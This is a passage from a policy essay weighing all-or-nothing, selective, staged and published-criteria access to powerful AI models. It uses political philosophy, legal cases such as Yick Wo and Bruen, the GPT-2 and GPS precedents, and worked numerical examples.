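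The security firm is in this position, and so is the bank, though less obviously. Since Lutnick could change the June list whenever he liked, a bank that relies on the model has a reason to avoid criticising the Commerce Department, whether or not anybody there would retaliate. The developers have similar reasons for caution. The Stimson Center notes that the government tightened its controls after a public clash with Anthropic over military use, which raised fears that officials could use safety measures to discipline companies. On Pettit's account, that power is objectionable even if officials have never used it this way.

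Pettit usually recommends putting a check on the power, a much milder step than forbidding anyone to choose. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he suggests that a state is legitimate when citizens can attribute an unwelcome decision to tough luck rather than a hostile will. The firm could probably see a refusal that way if officials had announced the conditions, given a reason and allowed an appeal, but hardly if it had been left off a list that nobody had explained.

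Non-domination also gives a state grounds for restricting access, because private people can dominate each other. A hospital is at the mercy of intruders if any competent one could steal its patient records. If releasing the model to everyone would put many hospitals in that position, a government that cares about non-domination has to weigh their exposure against the firm's dependence on officials. Neither obviously outweighs the other, and the comparison depends heavily on how quickly the hospitals can repair their software.

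### Making officials burden everyone

Another argument for treating everyone alike concerns what politicians dare to do. Justice Robert Jackson made it in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949). New York City had banned advertising vehicles from its streets because they distracted drivers and pedestrians, but it let businesses advertise their own goods on their delivery trucks. Railway Express sold advertising space on the sides of its trucks, of which it ran about 1,900 in the city. After a magistrate fined the company over posters for Camel cigarettes, a circus and a radio station, it objected that a poster is just as distracting on the advertiser's own truck.

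Jackson wrote that the best guard against arbitrary government is to make officials impose on everyone the principles they would impose on a minority. Officials who may "pick and choose only a few to whom they will apply legislation" escape the anger they would face if they burdened more people. A ban on all vehicle advertising would have hit the great New York newspapers, which advertised heavily on vehicles, and the city would have needed far better evidence to pass it. He considered this demand modest because a court that strikes down an unequal rule leaves the government free to pass a broader one.

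The events of June 2026 are a rough test of his argument. Lutnick's letter of 12 June targeted foreigners, a convenient minority because they cannot vote in American elections. But once Anthropic had cut everyone off, Americans objected loudly too. Security executives and members of Congress wrote letters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who discloses that he sits on one of Anthropic's advisory boards, warned in The Free Press that such a move could cripple AI progress. Lutnick soon withdrew the controls, but the narrower limit on Mythos 5 outlasted them.

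This is roughly what Jackson would have expected, though there are other explanations. Officials had better grounds for restricting Mythos 5 because of its hacking functions, and Anthropic made promises to get the controls lifted. Political pressure can also block good restrictions as well as bad ones. A government that could keep a dangerous model from criminals only by also taking it from its largest companies might decide to do nothing.

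Anyone who cites Jackson for the all-or-nothing view should know that he accepted a selective rule in the same case where he made the argument. He joined the other justices in upholding the fine against Railway Express, because he thought that carrying advertisements for hire differs enough from advertising one's own goods for the city to treat the two differently. The Court's main opinion, by Justice William Douglas, rejected an all-or-nothing rule, denying that equal protection requires that "all evils of the same genus be eradicated or none at all". That settles a point of American constitutional law, but it leaves open whether a selective rule is morally legitimate.

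### Who accepts the conclusion

Each of these writers either would allow a state to choose something between access for everyone and access for no one, or declines to rule it out.

| Writer | What the writer would permit |
|---|---|
| Hayek | Licences to sell poisons or firearms, for anyone who qualifies |
| Fuller | Managerial decisions about resources, which he did not expect general rules to govern |
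| Pettit | Official discretion that the people affected can contest |
| Jackson | Separate treatment of people who act for hire |
| Howard | Regulation of high-risk uses, with disclosure and safety checks |
| Ball | Certification of the largest AI companies by government-approved auditors |
| Stimson Center | Perhaps a temporary restriction on a model that is the first of its kind |

Some economists who built on Hayek come closer to requiring access for all or for none. They hold that a government may do much or little, as long as it does it for everyone alike. Even they seem to allow a condition that everyone may try to meet.

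Hayek also allowed for emergencies. He would let officials destroy a farmer's cattle to stop a disease, or pull down houses to stop a fire, as long as an independent court could judge whether the measure was necessary. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Hayek’s The Constitution of Liberty* (2016), a guide to his book, adds that he thought a majority could authorise the government to suspend civil liberties in an emergency. A government that closes a model to most users for a fortnight while it checks a reported weakness could appeal to these passages. They give less support to an indefinite list of approved users that no court can review.

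### Who keeps access when the public has none

Refusing a model to everyone does not stop its developer from using it. Ball writes that all the leading AI companies plan to spend a substantial share of their computing power running their own models internally to build better ones. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Amos Toh (2026), writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

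The government may keep access too. Leicht suggests that the National Security Agency would like an early look at the software flaws a new model can find, because the agency may be using some of them to spy on other countries and would want to act before anyone fixes them. Access for "none" could then mean access for one company and a few intelligence agencies. Someone who objects to a list of a hundred organisations because it concentrates power should find this worse.

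A strict defender of the all-or-nothing view can draw on Hayek to argue that "none" includes the company and the state. Hayek says that the chief safeguard against oppressive laws is that they bind the people who make them and that nobody has the power to grant exceptions. Under such a rule, the developer would have to lock away the model's weights and stop running it, and the intelligence agencies could not use it either.

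A ban on everyone's use of a model would be hard to enforce. Somebody has to run the model to learn how dangerous it is, so the ban needs an exception for testing, and inspectors would have to check that the company's own staff were not using the model for anything else. An intelligence agency that wanted to keep using it would be well placed to hide that. The testing exception seems harmless in principle, because it permits a kind of act without favouring any party. Inspection is the weak point, and a government that could not manage it would not really be denying access to everyone.

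A milder reply is that the state did not give the developer its access. Anthropic has Mythos because it built the model, and the all-or-nothing view concerns only advantages that a state grants or withholds. This reply has some force, but a state that forbids Anthropic to share the model also makes Anthropic's access exclusive. Howard objected that the 2023 proposals would do this and entrench a few firms in the name of safety.

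Access for all raises the same problem. When a company serves a model to the public, its staff can still use a version without the public's limits, and outsiders may not know how the versions differ. For the first two days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic switched users it suspected of distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, to a weaker model without telling them. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible, as the Stimson Center recounts. Howard concludes from such inequalities that the public needs the weights themselves.

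If he is right, a consistent defender of the all-or-nothing view must want the state either to let anyone download the model, which nobody can undo, or to stop even its makers from running it. A defender who finds both too extreme can ask only for equal access among customers. That is reasonable, but it leaves the developer, and perhaps the government, with the kind of privileged access that the general argument was supposed to rule out.

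### What the state owes to foreigners

The June letter excluded people for being foreign, and it is unclear whether "everyone" includes them. An export ban names no one, so it can look like a general rule. Hayek's test for classes suggests that it is not one, since most of the ban's support presumably comes from people it does not exclude. But Hayek was describing laws for members of one society, and he does not say whether the views of people abroad should count in judging support for a distinction.

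Thomas Nagel, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), gives a reason to think people abroad count for less. He argues that a state has to justify inequalities to its own citizens because it forces its rules on them and claims to act in their name. It does not claim to act in the name of people abroad. He thinks it owes them respect for their basic human rights and help in extreme need, but not equal treatment. He applies this to immigration, arguing that a country may turn people away without a justification they could accept, as long as it does not violate those rights.

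A German bank that cannot use Mythos seems to be in a similar position, since nobody has a basic human right to software that finds security flaws. A foreign hospital might have a somewhat stronger claim if hackers were putting its patients' lives at risk. Even then, the United States could meet its duty by sending the hospital fixes for the flaws without giving it access to the model.

Nagel's argument gives much less support to Lutnick's actual letter. The letter covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom presumably lived in the United States, had to pay its taxes and could be imprisoned for breaking its laws. If coercion creates the duty to justify unequal treatment, an engineer on a work visa has nearly as good a claim to a justification as a citizen does.

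Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006), object that Nagel leaves out everything between emergency aid and full equality. When countries depend heavily on one another, they argue, people abroad can have a claim to have their interests given some weight and their complaints heard, even if they have no claim to equal shares. This seems closer to what American allies wanted in 2026. European officials could reasonably ask for notice, reasons and a way to apply without showing that every European firm deserved the same terms as an American one.

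Before the June order, Leicht had described how officials in allied capitals looked through Anthropic's list of its first Mythos partners and found only companies based in the United States. He feared that the world would divide into countries with frontier AI and countries without it, and he expected the US government to use access as leverage in unrelated trade disputes. In Pettit's terms, that would be domination of one country by another, even while the access lasted. The Stimson Center expects some countries to protect themselves by adopting Chinese models.

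Leicht proposes that allied countries gain leverage by offering American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for contracts that guarantee access. If Washington then cut an ally off, American companies would have expensive data centres without power and a strong reason to lobby against the decision. An ally with such a contract would be less dependent on American goodwill, although a poor country with no cheap energy to offer would remain as dependent as before.

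Whether "everyone" includes foreigners also affects what the all-or-nothing view recommends. If it does, releasing a model means releasing it to the foreign military intelligence services that Lutnick feared, and a cautious government will choose "none" far more often than it would if only its own citizens were involved. If it doesn't, the government has to check users' citizenship, and it has already decided that some people may use the model and others may not.

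## The case for selective and staged access

A government that lets some people use a model and refuses others needs a reason for treating them differently. Defenders of selective access argue that people differ in how much danger they pose and how much good they can do with the model. John Stuart Mill worked through a version of this problem in 1859, in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, using the sale of poisons as his example.

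### Mill on poisons

Mill thought a state could rightly ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also buy poison for innocent and useful purposes, and any restriction aimed at murderers burdens these buyers too. He thought the restriction burdened the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. Applied to AI, his view implies that the security firm has a stronger complaint than Anthropic does.

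Mill accepts that a state may act before a crime happens, but he considers this power much easier to abuse than the power to punish. Nearly everything a free person does could make some crime easier, so officials can describe almost any freedom as a danger. He therefore compares rules for selling poison by how much they burden an innocent buyer. He accepts a warning label because no buyer could want to be unaware that the bottle contains poison. He rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because it would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses.

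Mill prefers a register of poison sales. The seller would write down the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the kind and quantity of poison, and the purpose the buyer gave. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness. The process would take an honest buyer a few minutes and would leave evidence if the poison were used for murder.

Mill thus prefers keeping records to requiring permission. A company that serves an AI model could follow him closely by checking each customer's identity, asking how they plan to use the model and logging their requests. The bank, the security firm and the hospital would get access, and so would the anonymous applicant after giving a name.

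Anyone who wants officials to select users has to explain why such a register isn't enough. The best explanation is that a register works mainly by making people afraid of getting caught. Mill's poisoner bought the poison in person and lived within reach of the police. An intruder may live abroad, sign up under a stolen identity, and use a single flaw to break into thousands of computers before anyone reads the log. Mill does not discuss cases where the police cannot reach the culprit, or can do so only after an irreparable loss. In those cases, prevention has to happen before the sale.

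He does let the state treat some people differently. Someone convicted of violence while drunk may face a penalty for getting drunk again that nobody else faces. He would also let only people of known or "vouched-for" respectability sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, because crimes tend to start in such places. But he opposes limiting the number of pubs to keep drink from people who would abuse it, since that inconveniences everyone because of a few.

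These examples support selective access less than its defenders might hope. Unlike the drunkard, the six-person firm has done nothing to bring a restriction on itself. And a list of a hundred approved organisations looks more like a limit on the number of pubs than a requirement that publicans be respectable, which any decent person can meet.

### Unequal risk

Some applicants would misuse a powerful model, and others would fail to protect their access to it. An anonymous applicant may be a thief. A hospital with one security employee almost certainly isn't, but an intruder who stole that employee's password could use the model in the hospital's name. Approved users also become more attractive targets as the model improves. A careful official would therefore ask both what an applicant intends to do and how well it protects its accounts.

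Toh and Jain turn this into a principle they call proportionate accessibility. The more capable and autonomous a system is, and the more harm it could do, the fewer people should have it and the more conditions they should meet. The principle also requires openness where the danger is small. A modest model that teaches students how AI works should be free to download, and its users can stay anonymous. Toh and Jain think locking down harmless systems out of fear of frontier ones is as much a mistake as giving everyone each new capability.

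One objection is that officials cannot see intentions and have to judge by outward signs such as size, reputation or nationality, so they will refuse some people who would have done no harm. Defenders can reply that a refusal is not an accusation, just as a pharmacist who locks up the morphine is not calling every customer an addict. But a firm that is refused still loses business if its competitors have the model. The argument from risk therefore works only if the danger is large enough to outweigh such losses, and it is much weaker for a model that is only slightly better than what anyone can download.

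### Unequal need

Early access for the people who maintain Linux may do more good than access for a thousand ordinary users. Linux is an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers, so when its maintainers repair a flaw, they protect everyone who depends on those servers, whereas a bank that repairs its own website protects its own customers. A hospital that is short of vaccine gives it to the nurses first for a similar reason, since a healthy nurse protects the patients.

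The same dependence makes shared software an attractive target. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in a routine update from SolarWinds, a company whose software other organisations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers received the update. Most could not have found the code themselves. They would have benefited more from SolarWinds finding the intrusion than from having a better security tool of their own.

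Under this argument, the people left out get something in return. Officials can tell the firm that the maintainers went first because their repairs protect the firm too, which is a better reason than favoritism. The argument works only if the maintainers repair the flaws and the repairs reach everyone else.

The R Street Institute argues that AI has not changed the basic task, which is to find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them, and that there are better strategies than giving the leading tools only to selected users. Supporters of selective access agree about the task, but they think it matters who gets the model first. An attacker needs one unpatched flaw, while a defender has to find it, write and test a fix, and persuade users to install it. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker may exploit the flaw before the fix is installed.

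### Staged release and GPT-2

AI developers tried staged release before any government asked for it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text, but published only the smallest of four versions. It worried that people would use the larger ones to produce convincing disinformation and spam. It published the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

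Outside research partners helped with those studies, so OpenAI was combining a staged release for the public with selective access for a few. Each stage also gave the company a chance to stop. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that the company planned to publish the largest version in a few months, but that malicious use or a partner's findings could change the plan.

The partners found things that mattered to the decision. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could retrain the models to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI itself built a detector that caught about 95%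 of the largest version's text, but judged it not good enough to rely on alone.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse. This is weak support for staging, because GPT-2 might have done little harm even if OpenAI had published every version on the first day. OpenAI also admitted that it could not know of every threat and that a determined group could build a similar model. According to a history by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during those nine months. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

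A leak can also cause staging to fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. A staged release therefore delays wider access to a capability only while the developer's files are secure and nobody else has an equally good model. Because open models in 2026 are so close behind the best closed ones, a government could expect a delay of months, not years.

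Somebody also has to choose the early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey by researchers at Stanford, suggests a neutral "staged release board" to do this. Outside researchers who depend on a developer for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering findings, and a board that controlled access would remove that pressure. Researchers who depended on a government for access would have the same worry, so a public board would need some independence from officials whose policies the researchers might criticize.

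### Structured access and the distribution of power

Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for letting people use a model under controls without giving them the model itself. He does not count the GPT-2 release as an example, because OpenAI was still only deciding which files to publish. He also considers model size a crude control, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses.

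When OpenAI later ran GPT-3 on its own machines, it could set different rules for different uses. It treated some uses, such as picking keywords out of a passage, as generally safe. It banned others, such as spam, and judged others, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Shevlane suggested that developers could also give different kinds of users different levels of access and withdraw a capability that turned out to be dangerous. This makes mistakes easier to correct, though any harm already done remains.

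Shevlane also answers the objection that such control concentrates power, which Howard later raised against proposals to license AI developers. Someone who receives a model without conditions can use it as they like, but has no say in how others use it. If everyone could download a flaw-finding model, the hospital and the intruder would both have a copy, and the hospital would have no more control over the intruder than before. Shevlane thinks people can share power over how others use a model only through common rules, such as government standards for who gets which capabilities.

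He also doubts that freely available technology mainly helps the weak. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but not everyone has the power to make arrests. Likewise, an employee cannot simply start using an AI surveillance system to monitor the boss.

The handcuffs example fits surveillance better than computer security. A six-person firm needs no special authority to find flaws in a client's software, so it would gain a good deal from a model that finds them. Shevlane's point about common rules is stronger, but it depends on the public helping to make them, so it does not support a framework that the public cannot read, like the one the White House finished in August 2026.

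### Differential access for defenders

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed "differential access", in which AI developers deliberately favour the people who defend computer systems. Its *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes a strategy that promotes access among defenders while limiting access to capabilities that could threaten national security. Promoting access was the newer part, since developers had usually asked how criminals might misuse a capability and had paid less attention to whether a water company could safely use it.

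The institute proposes that developers become more selective about access as a model becomes more dangerous. For weak capabilities, they should promote access, perhaps by publishing the model's weights or helping defenders pay for the tools. For stronger ones, they should give verified defenders more of the model's functions than the public gets. They should deny access by default only for the most dangerous capabilities, such as one that would let a small criminal gang attack as effectively as a state. Even then, a few defenders should benefit. If the developer thought the model too dangerous to share at all, it could use the model to test other organisations' defences and tell them what it found.

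The institute would choose among defenders by asking how much damage would follow if an organisation failed, and how well it could use and guard the model. The large bank would probably rank high on both. The security firm is less important to society but, if competent, can protect many clients. The institute would put such firms in a second priority group. The anonymous applicant provides no information that anyone could assess.

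The hospital is the hard case. Its patients would suffer if its systems failed, which is a reason to give it access, but it has only one person to keep the model's results secure, which is a reason to refuse. The institute would give such organisations high priority and extra help, or give access to a company that could protect many of them at once. This seems sensible, though it takes far more work than sending out passwords. A 2026 Lawfare article by the team that wrote the 2025 proposal said that neither Anthropic, with its small group of users, nor OpenAI, with its broader system of tiers, had a concrete plan for turning access into better defence at the organisations that need it most.

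They had also acknowledged the drawbacks of restriction. If only a few defenders can use a powerful model and a hostile state steals it or builds its own, everyone else faces attacks they have had no chance to prepare for. Badly designed tiers can also widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. They also conceded that it is hard to justify any particular level of restriction without a detailed account of who would attack whom, and how.

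The 2025 proposal was mainly for companies, but some writers in 2026 wanted the government to take charge. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call the companies' programmes important but limited, and ask the administration to expand them. A commentary in War on the Rocks proposes giving full-strength hacking tools to qualified defenders at federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors. Use of the tools would be logged and open to audit, which resembles Mill's register, except that here the record is a condition for people who already have permission. The government would admit more defenders quickly during a major incident.

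Toh and Jain propose a broader system of three tiers, for learning, for research and development, and for frontier work. A model goes into the highest tier that its capability, autonomy, field of use or declared purpose requires, so a developer could not release a dangerous model to everyone by calling it educational. Independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would set the tiers and publish the criteria. The proposal is similar to those that call for published conditions for every applicant, and quite different from the unexplained list that the commerce secretary sent Anthropic in June.

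### The degraded GPS signal

The United States has restricted a dual-use technology selectively before. During the 1990s, in a practice called Selective Availability, it deliberately made the public Global Positioning System (GPS) signal less accurate than the military one. Civilian readings could be wrong by 100 metres, and only the US military could use the system's full accuracy, as Lopez reported in Flight International when the practice ended.

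On 1 May 2000, President Clinton stopped the government from deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals. His *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) described GPS as dual-use and said that civilians would be able to find their position up to ten times more accurately. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) presented the change as a way to bring the benefits of government technology to civilian and commercial users.

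The armed forces could accept this because, according to a government fact sheet, *GPS SA Factsheet*, they had shown that they could degrade the signal in one region without affecting the rest of the world. Seven years later, when the government decided to build its next satellites without Selective Availability, the general in charge of the programme told Inside GNSS that the feature had not worked well and had been "relatively indiscriminate".

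This history offers some support for staged access. A government kept the best version of a technology for itself until it had a more precise way to protect itself, then gave everyone access. Officials could likewise restrict who uses an AI system and lift the restriction once better filters or repaired software made it unnecessary. But the general's remark suggests that civilians put up with a worse signal for years in return for little security.

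We can learn almost nothing from Selective Availability about choosing among members of the public, because every civilian got the same signal without having to apply. The government also owned the GPS satellites, while Anthropic and OpenAI own their models. Someone who holds the milder all-or-nothing view, on which equal treatment is required only among customers, could consistently accept Selective Availability.

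Turning off Selective Availability in GPS did not settle the matter either, because the government could have turned it on again. The official page *Selective Availability* explains that the 2007 decision removed an uncertainty that had worried civilian users around the world. They had received the full signal for seven years and still cared that the government could take it away. Organisations on the commerce secretary's June 2026 list had more reason to worry.

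### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate when selection is worthwhile. Suppose 990 harmless people and 10 malicious people want to use a model. Each harmless user would gain 1, and each malicious user would cause a loss of 300. If the state admits everyone, the gains total 990 and the losses total 3,000, for a net result of −2,010. If it admits no one, the net result is 0.

Now suppose officials can screen applicants, though not perfectly. Careful screening admits 90% of the harmless users and 5% of the malicious ones. Leaky screening admits the same share of harmless users but 30% of the malicious ones. The last column shows what happens if each malicious user causes a loss of only 50.

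| Rule | Harmless users admitted | Malicious users admitted | Total if each malicious user costs 300 | Total if each costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 990 | 10 | −2,010 | +490 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful screening | 891 | 0.5 on average | +741 | +866 |
| Leaky screening | 891 | 3 | −9 | +741 |

With the higher loss, careful screening does better than either admitting everyone or admitting no one, even though it turns away 99 harmless people and sometimes lets in a malicious one. Leaky screening does slightly worse than admitting no one. Harmless users fare the same under both kinds of screening, so the results differ only because of how many malicious users get through. If screening admitted the same share of harmless and malicious users, it would be no better than a lottery, and with these numbers any lottery does worse than a ban.

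Taking need into account changes the totals. Suppose 50 of the harmless users maintain software that everyone relies on, and giving each of them access brings other people an extra benefit of 10. Leaky screening admits 45 of them, which raises its total from −9 to 441. A short list of those 50 yields 550 if they all use the model well and guard their access to it. If an intruder got one user's password and caused the usual loss of 300, the total would fall to 250. Careful screening of all 1,000 applicants would yield 1,191. So a short list of important defenders can make sense while officials are bad at judging everybody else, but it becomes wasteful as their judgment improves.

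The last column of the table could describe a later stage, after defenders have repaired the worst flaws and a malicious user can do less damage. Admitting everyone then yields 490, and careful screening yields 866. But the table leaves out the burdens of screening. Officials have to check applicants, applicants have to fill in forms and wait, and the power to choose may invite favouritism. If these burdens outweigh the gain of 376, the state does better by admitting everyone. If the loss per malicious user fell to about 10, screening would do no good even without these burdens, because the benefit lost by turning away 99 harmless people would exceed the harm prevented. A government that stages access could use this sort of comparison to decide when to widen it.

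Real losses are much harder to estimate than these. Some malicious users could also get a similar model elsewhere, as people did with GPT-2. If half of them could, refusing all ten would prevent only half of the loss of 3,000. On these numbers, a ban would still be better than admitting everyone, but by 510 instead of 2,010.

### What an opponent has to show

A defender of the all-or-nothing view can question how accurate the screening is. If each malicious user admitted causes a loss of 300, and 90% of harmless users are admitted, selection does worse than a ban once slightly less than 30% of malicious users are admitted. Officials may not know whether their screening is accurate enough, because a malicious user who has fooled them looks just like a harmless one until something goes wrong. This is a serious objection to screening strangers by their paperwork, but a weaker one to admitting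 a short list of organisations that have maintained important software for years.

The opponent can instead accept that the screening is accurate and argue that choosing who gets access does too much harm. One such harm, which the table leaves out, is the dependence on officials that worries Pettit. In the first case, careful screening would stop being the best option only if such harms exceeded 741, and the state would then do better to admit no one. In the second case, harms above 376 would be enough. The objection therefore gets stronger as the danger falls, and it matters most when a restriction outlasts the emergency that led to it.

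Finally, the opponent can argue that equal treatment forbids excluding some harmless people for the benefit of others, whatever the total gains and losses. Adding up gains and losses does treat the benefit to others as enough to justify turning away 99 harmless people. But a ban would exclude those 99 too, along with the other 891, so their complaint cannot simply be that they lack the model. An opponent who prefers a ban has to explain why lacking the model is worse for them when others have it than when nobody does.

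## The case for published criteria open to every applicant

People who fail a flying test are worse off than those who pass, but they rarely complain that the state should have banned everyone from flying. Doctors may prescribe morphine, though their patients may not. Hardly anyone describes these rules as the government picking winners, because anyone can find out what the licence requires, try to meet the requirements, and get the licence if they succeed.

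Defenders of published criteria think this comparison explains what was wrong with the lists of June 2026. They object to the officials' discretion and see nothing wrong with unequal access by itself. The security firm had no way to earn a place, and it could have complained about that even if the officials had chosen wisely. Friedrich Hayek described an early version of the same idea, in which anyone qualified for a licence to sell poison could claim one in court.

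### Two ways to license a handgun

In American gun law, discretionary licensing is called "may issue" and open-criteria licensing is called "shall issue." A "may issue" law lets officials refuse an applicant who meets the written requirements, while a "shall issue" law requires them to approve anyone who does.

In New York, then a may-issue state, a resident had to show "proper cause" to carry a concealed handgun in public for self-defence. No statute defined the phrase, and the state's courts took it to mean a special need for protection that set the applicant apart from the general community. Living in a high-crime area did not count. Robert Nash, who lived near Albany, had a licence for hunting and target shooting. In 2016, after a string of robberies in his neighbourhood, he asked an official to lift the licence's restrictions, and the official refused. A court could review such a refusal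 but had to uphold it if the record showed any rational basis for it.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the proper-cause requirement in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). It counted 43 shall-issue states and said that nothing in its analysis should suggest their systems were unconstitutional. Those states often require a background check or a safety course, and the Court thought their officials followed "narrow, objective, and definite standards". But it did not rule out challenges to a shall-issue system if long waits or exorbitant fees kept ordinary people from exercising their right.

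*Bruen* is a limited precedent for AI. The Court was protecting a constitutional right to bear arms, and nobody has a constitutional right to use Mythos 5. The Court also objected to the demand for a special need, so New York would presumably have lost even if it had defined that need precisely and published the definition. The comparison is still useful because Anthropic said the organisations on the June list operated and defended critical infrastructure, which is a sort of special need. The six-person firm is in Nash's position because it wants the model for ordinary work.

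It may also be hard to tell from a licensing law's wording how officials apply it. The Court noted that Delaware's law gave officials discretion, yet the state denied only 112 of the 5,680 applications and renewals it processed in fiscal year 2022, about 2%. Officials in charge of an AI access list could be equally generous, but applicants would still depend on them to remain so.

### Laundries, steam engines and newspaper boxes

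In 1880 San Francisco made it a crime to run a laundry in a wooden building without the board of supervisors' consent. California's highest court treated this as a precaution against fire, which was plausible in a city where nine-tenths of the houses were wooden. Of the city's 320 laundries, about 310 were in wooden buildings, and Chinese immigrants ran about 240.

Yick Wo had run a laundry in the same building for 22 years. The fire wardens had approved his stoves and the health officer his drains. The supervisors still refused him consent to operate. They also refused 200 other Chinese applicants, while granting all but one of the applications from people who were not Chinese. Yick Wo kept working, was fined $10, and was jailed when he did not pay.

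The U.S. Supreme Court freed him in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). The judgment rested on the discrimination against Chinese applicants, but the Court also criticised the ordinance for giving the supervisors "a naked and arbitrary power to give or withhold consent". If a qualified applicant sued, the supervisors could answer that the law let them refuse without a reason. Laundries that had consent were also insecure, because the supervisors could withdraw it. The Court called both groups "tenants at will" of their own livelihoods. The bank on the June list was in much the same position.

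The Court left room for officials to use judgement. It contrasted the laundry ordinance with tavern licensing, where an official has to decide whether the applicant is a fit person to keep a tavern. That is a question of fact, which the official is supposed to decide somewhat as a judge would. By the same reasoning, an official could decide whether a hospital is able to keep a model's results secure, as long as the rules make that the criterion.

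Judge Sawyer, who had heard a companion case in a lower court, came closest to stating the principle of open criteria. He objected that the right to run a laundry did not depend on "prescribed conditions giving a right to anybody complying with them". He also argued that the city could not have thought washing clothes in wooden buildings was dangerous in itself, since it was willing to let some people do it. That inference does not carry over to AI, because a model that finds software flaws may be safe when a bank uses it and dangerous when a thief does. Giving the bank access therefore does not show that the restriction is a pretext.

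In *Yick Wo* the Court also quoted at length from a Maryland case about steam engines, which were useful and dangerous in roughly the way frontier models are. A Baltimore ordinance let the mayor order a business to remove its engine on six months' notice, and gave him no rules to follow. The Maryland court declared the ordinance void and pointed out that the businesses he left alone might profit when he ordered their neighbours' engines removed.

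A century later, the Cleveland suburb of Lakewood let its mayor decide which newspapers could put coin-operated boxes on public property. He had to give reasons for a refusal, and the newspaper could appeal to the city council, but he could impose any terms he considered necessary and reasonable. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held by four votes to three that this discretion was unconstitutional, although the newspaper that sued had never applied for a permit.

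They reasoned that a newspaper that needs the mayor's approval every year will hesitate to criticise him, even if he never abuses his power. When the law sets no standards, a court also cannot easily tell an honest refusal from a spiteful one, because the mayor can always think of a reason afterwards. The ordinance's requirement that he give reasons therefore did not save it, and a quick appeal would not have saved it either.

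Lakewood also argued that because it could ban newspaper boxes altogether, it could allow some of them. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that a total ban would be lawful but rejected the conclusion, because a ban treats all newspapers alike, while a permit granted at the mayor's discretion lets him choose among them. Defenders of the all-or-nothing view could cite this reasoning, but the Court's remedy was for the city to adopt neutral criteria.

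*Lakewood* is about speech, and the Court distinguished it from cases about coal mines, railways and dairies, where a business can challenge the law only over how officials have actually applied it to that business. It is unclear whether AI models should be treated like speech or like those industries. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a language model, as an amplified form of their own speech, but probably not the model's weights. The Supreme Court has ruled on neither question. Some of that text, such as a list of flaws in a bank's software, also seems further from ordinary speech than a newspaper does.

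Mark and Scher say that if the First Amendment does apply, a licensing scheme for AI may need four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. They were writing about government approval of a model's release, but the concern in *Lakewood* is that officials will favour some speakers over others, so it seems to apply more strongly when officials choose individual users.

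### A five-part test

These cases suggest a test for any scheme that lets some people use an AI model and refuses others. The test is reconstructed from the cases as a group and goes further than any one of the decisions.

1. Officials publish the standards before anyone applies.
2. They give each refused applicant a reason that refers to those standards.
3. They decide by a fixed deadline.
4. A refused applicant can appeal to someone independent, who checks the decision against the standards.
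5. Officials owe approval to everyone who qualifies.

The parts work badly on their own. Lakewood's mayor had to give reasons, but without standards he could give any reason he liked. Nash could go to court, but the judges deferred to officials on what "proper cause" meant. A scheme with very good standards could still fail every applicant if officials never answered applications.

Chicago's permits for large events in public parks come close to meeting this standard. According to the legal reference site FindLaw, officials could refuse a permit only on one of 13 specified grounds, and had to process the application within 28 days and explain any refusal. The applicant could appeal to the head of the park district and then to a state court. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme in 2002 against a challenge from a group that wanted to legalise marijuana, according to *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*,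 an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of First Amendment law.

### Licences for dangerous pathogens

Frontier models are more dangerous than anything a park permit covers, but the United States also uses mostly published criteria to license access to dangerous germs. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture, including the pathogens that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola. The agencies publish the list of agents.

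Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent has to register, including universities, companies and government laboratories. The state therefore does not exempt itself, as it might under a ban on releasing an AI model. There are some exceptions. For example, a hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample does not have to register if it reports the find and promptly destroys the sample or transfers it to a registered laboratory.

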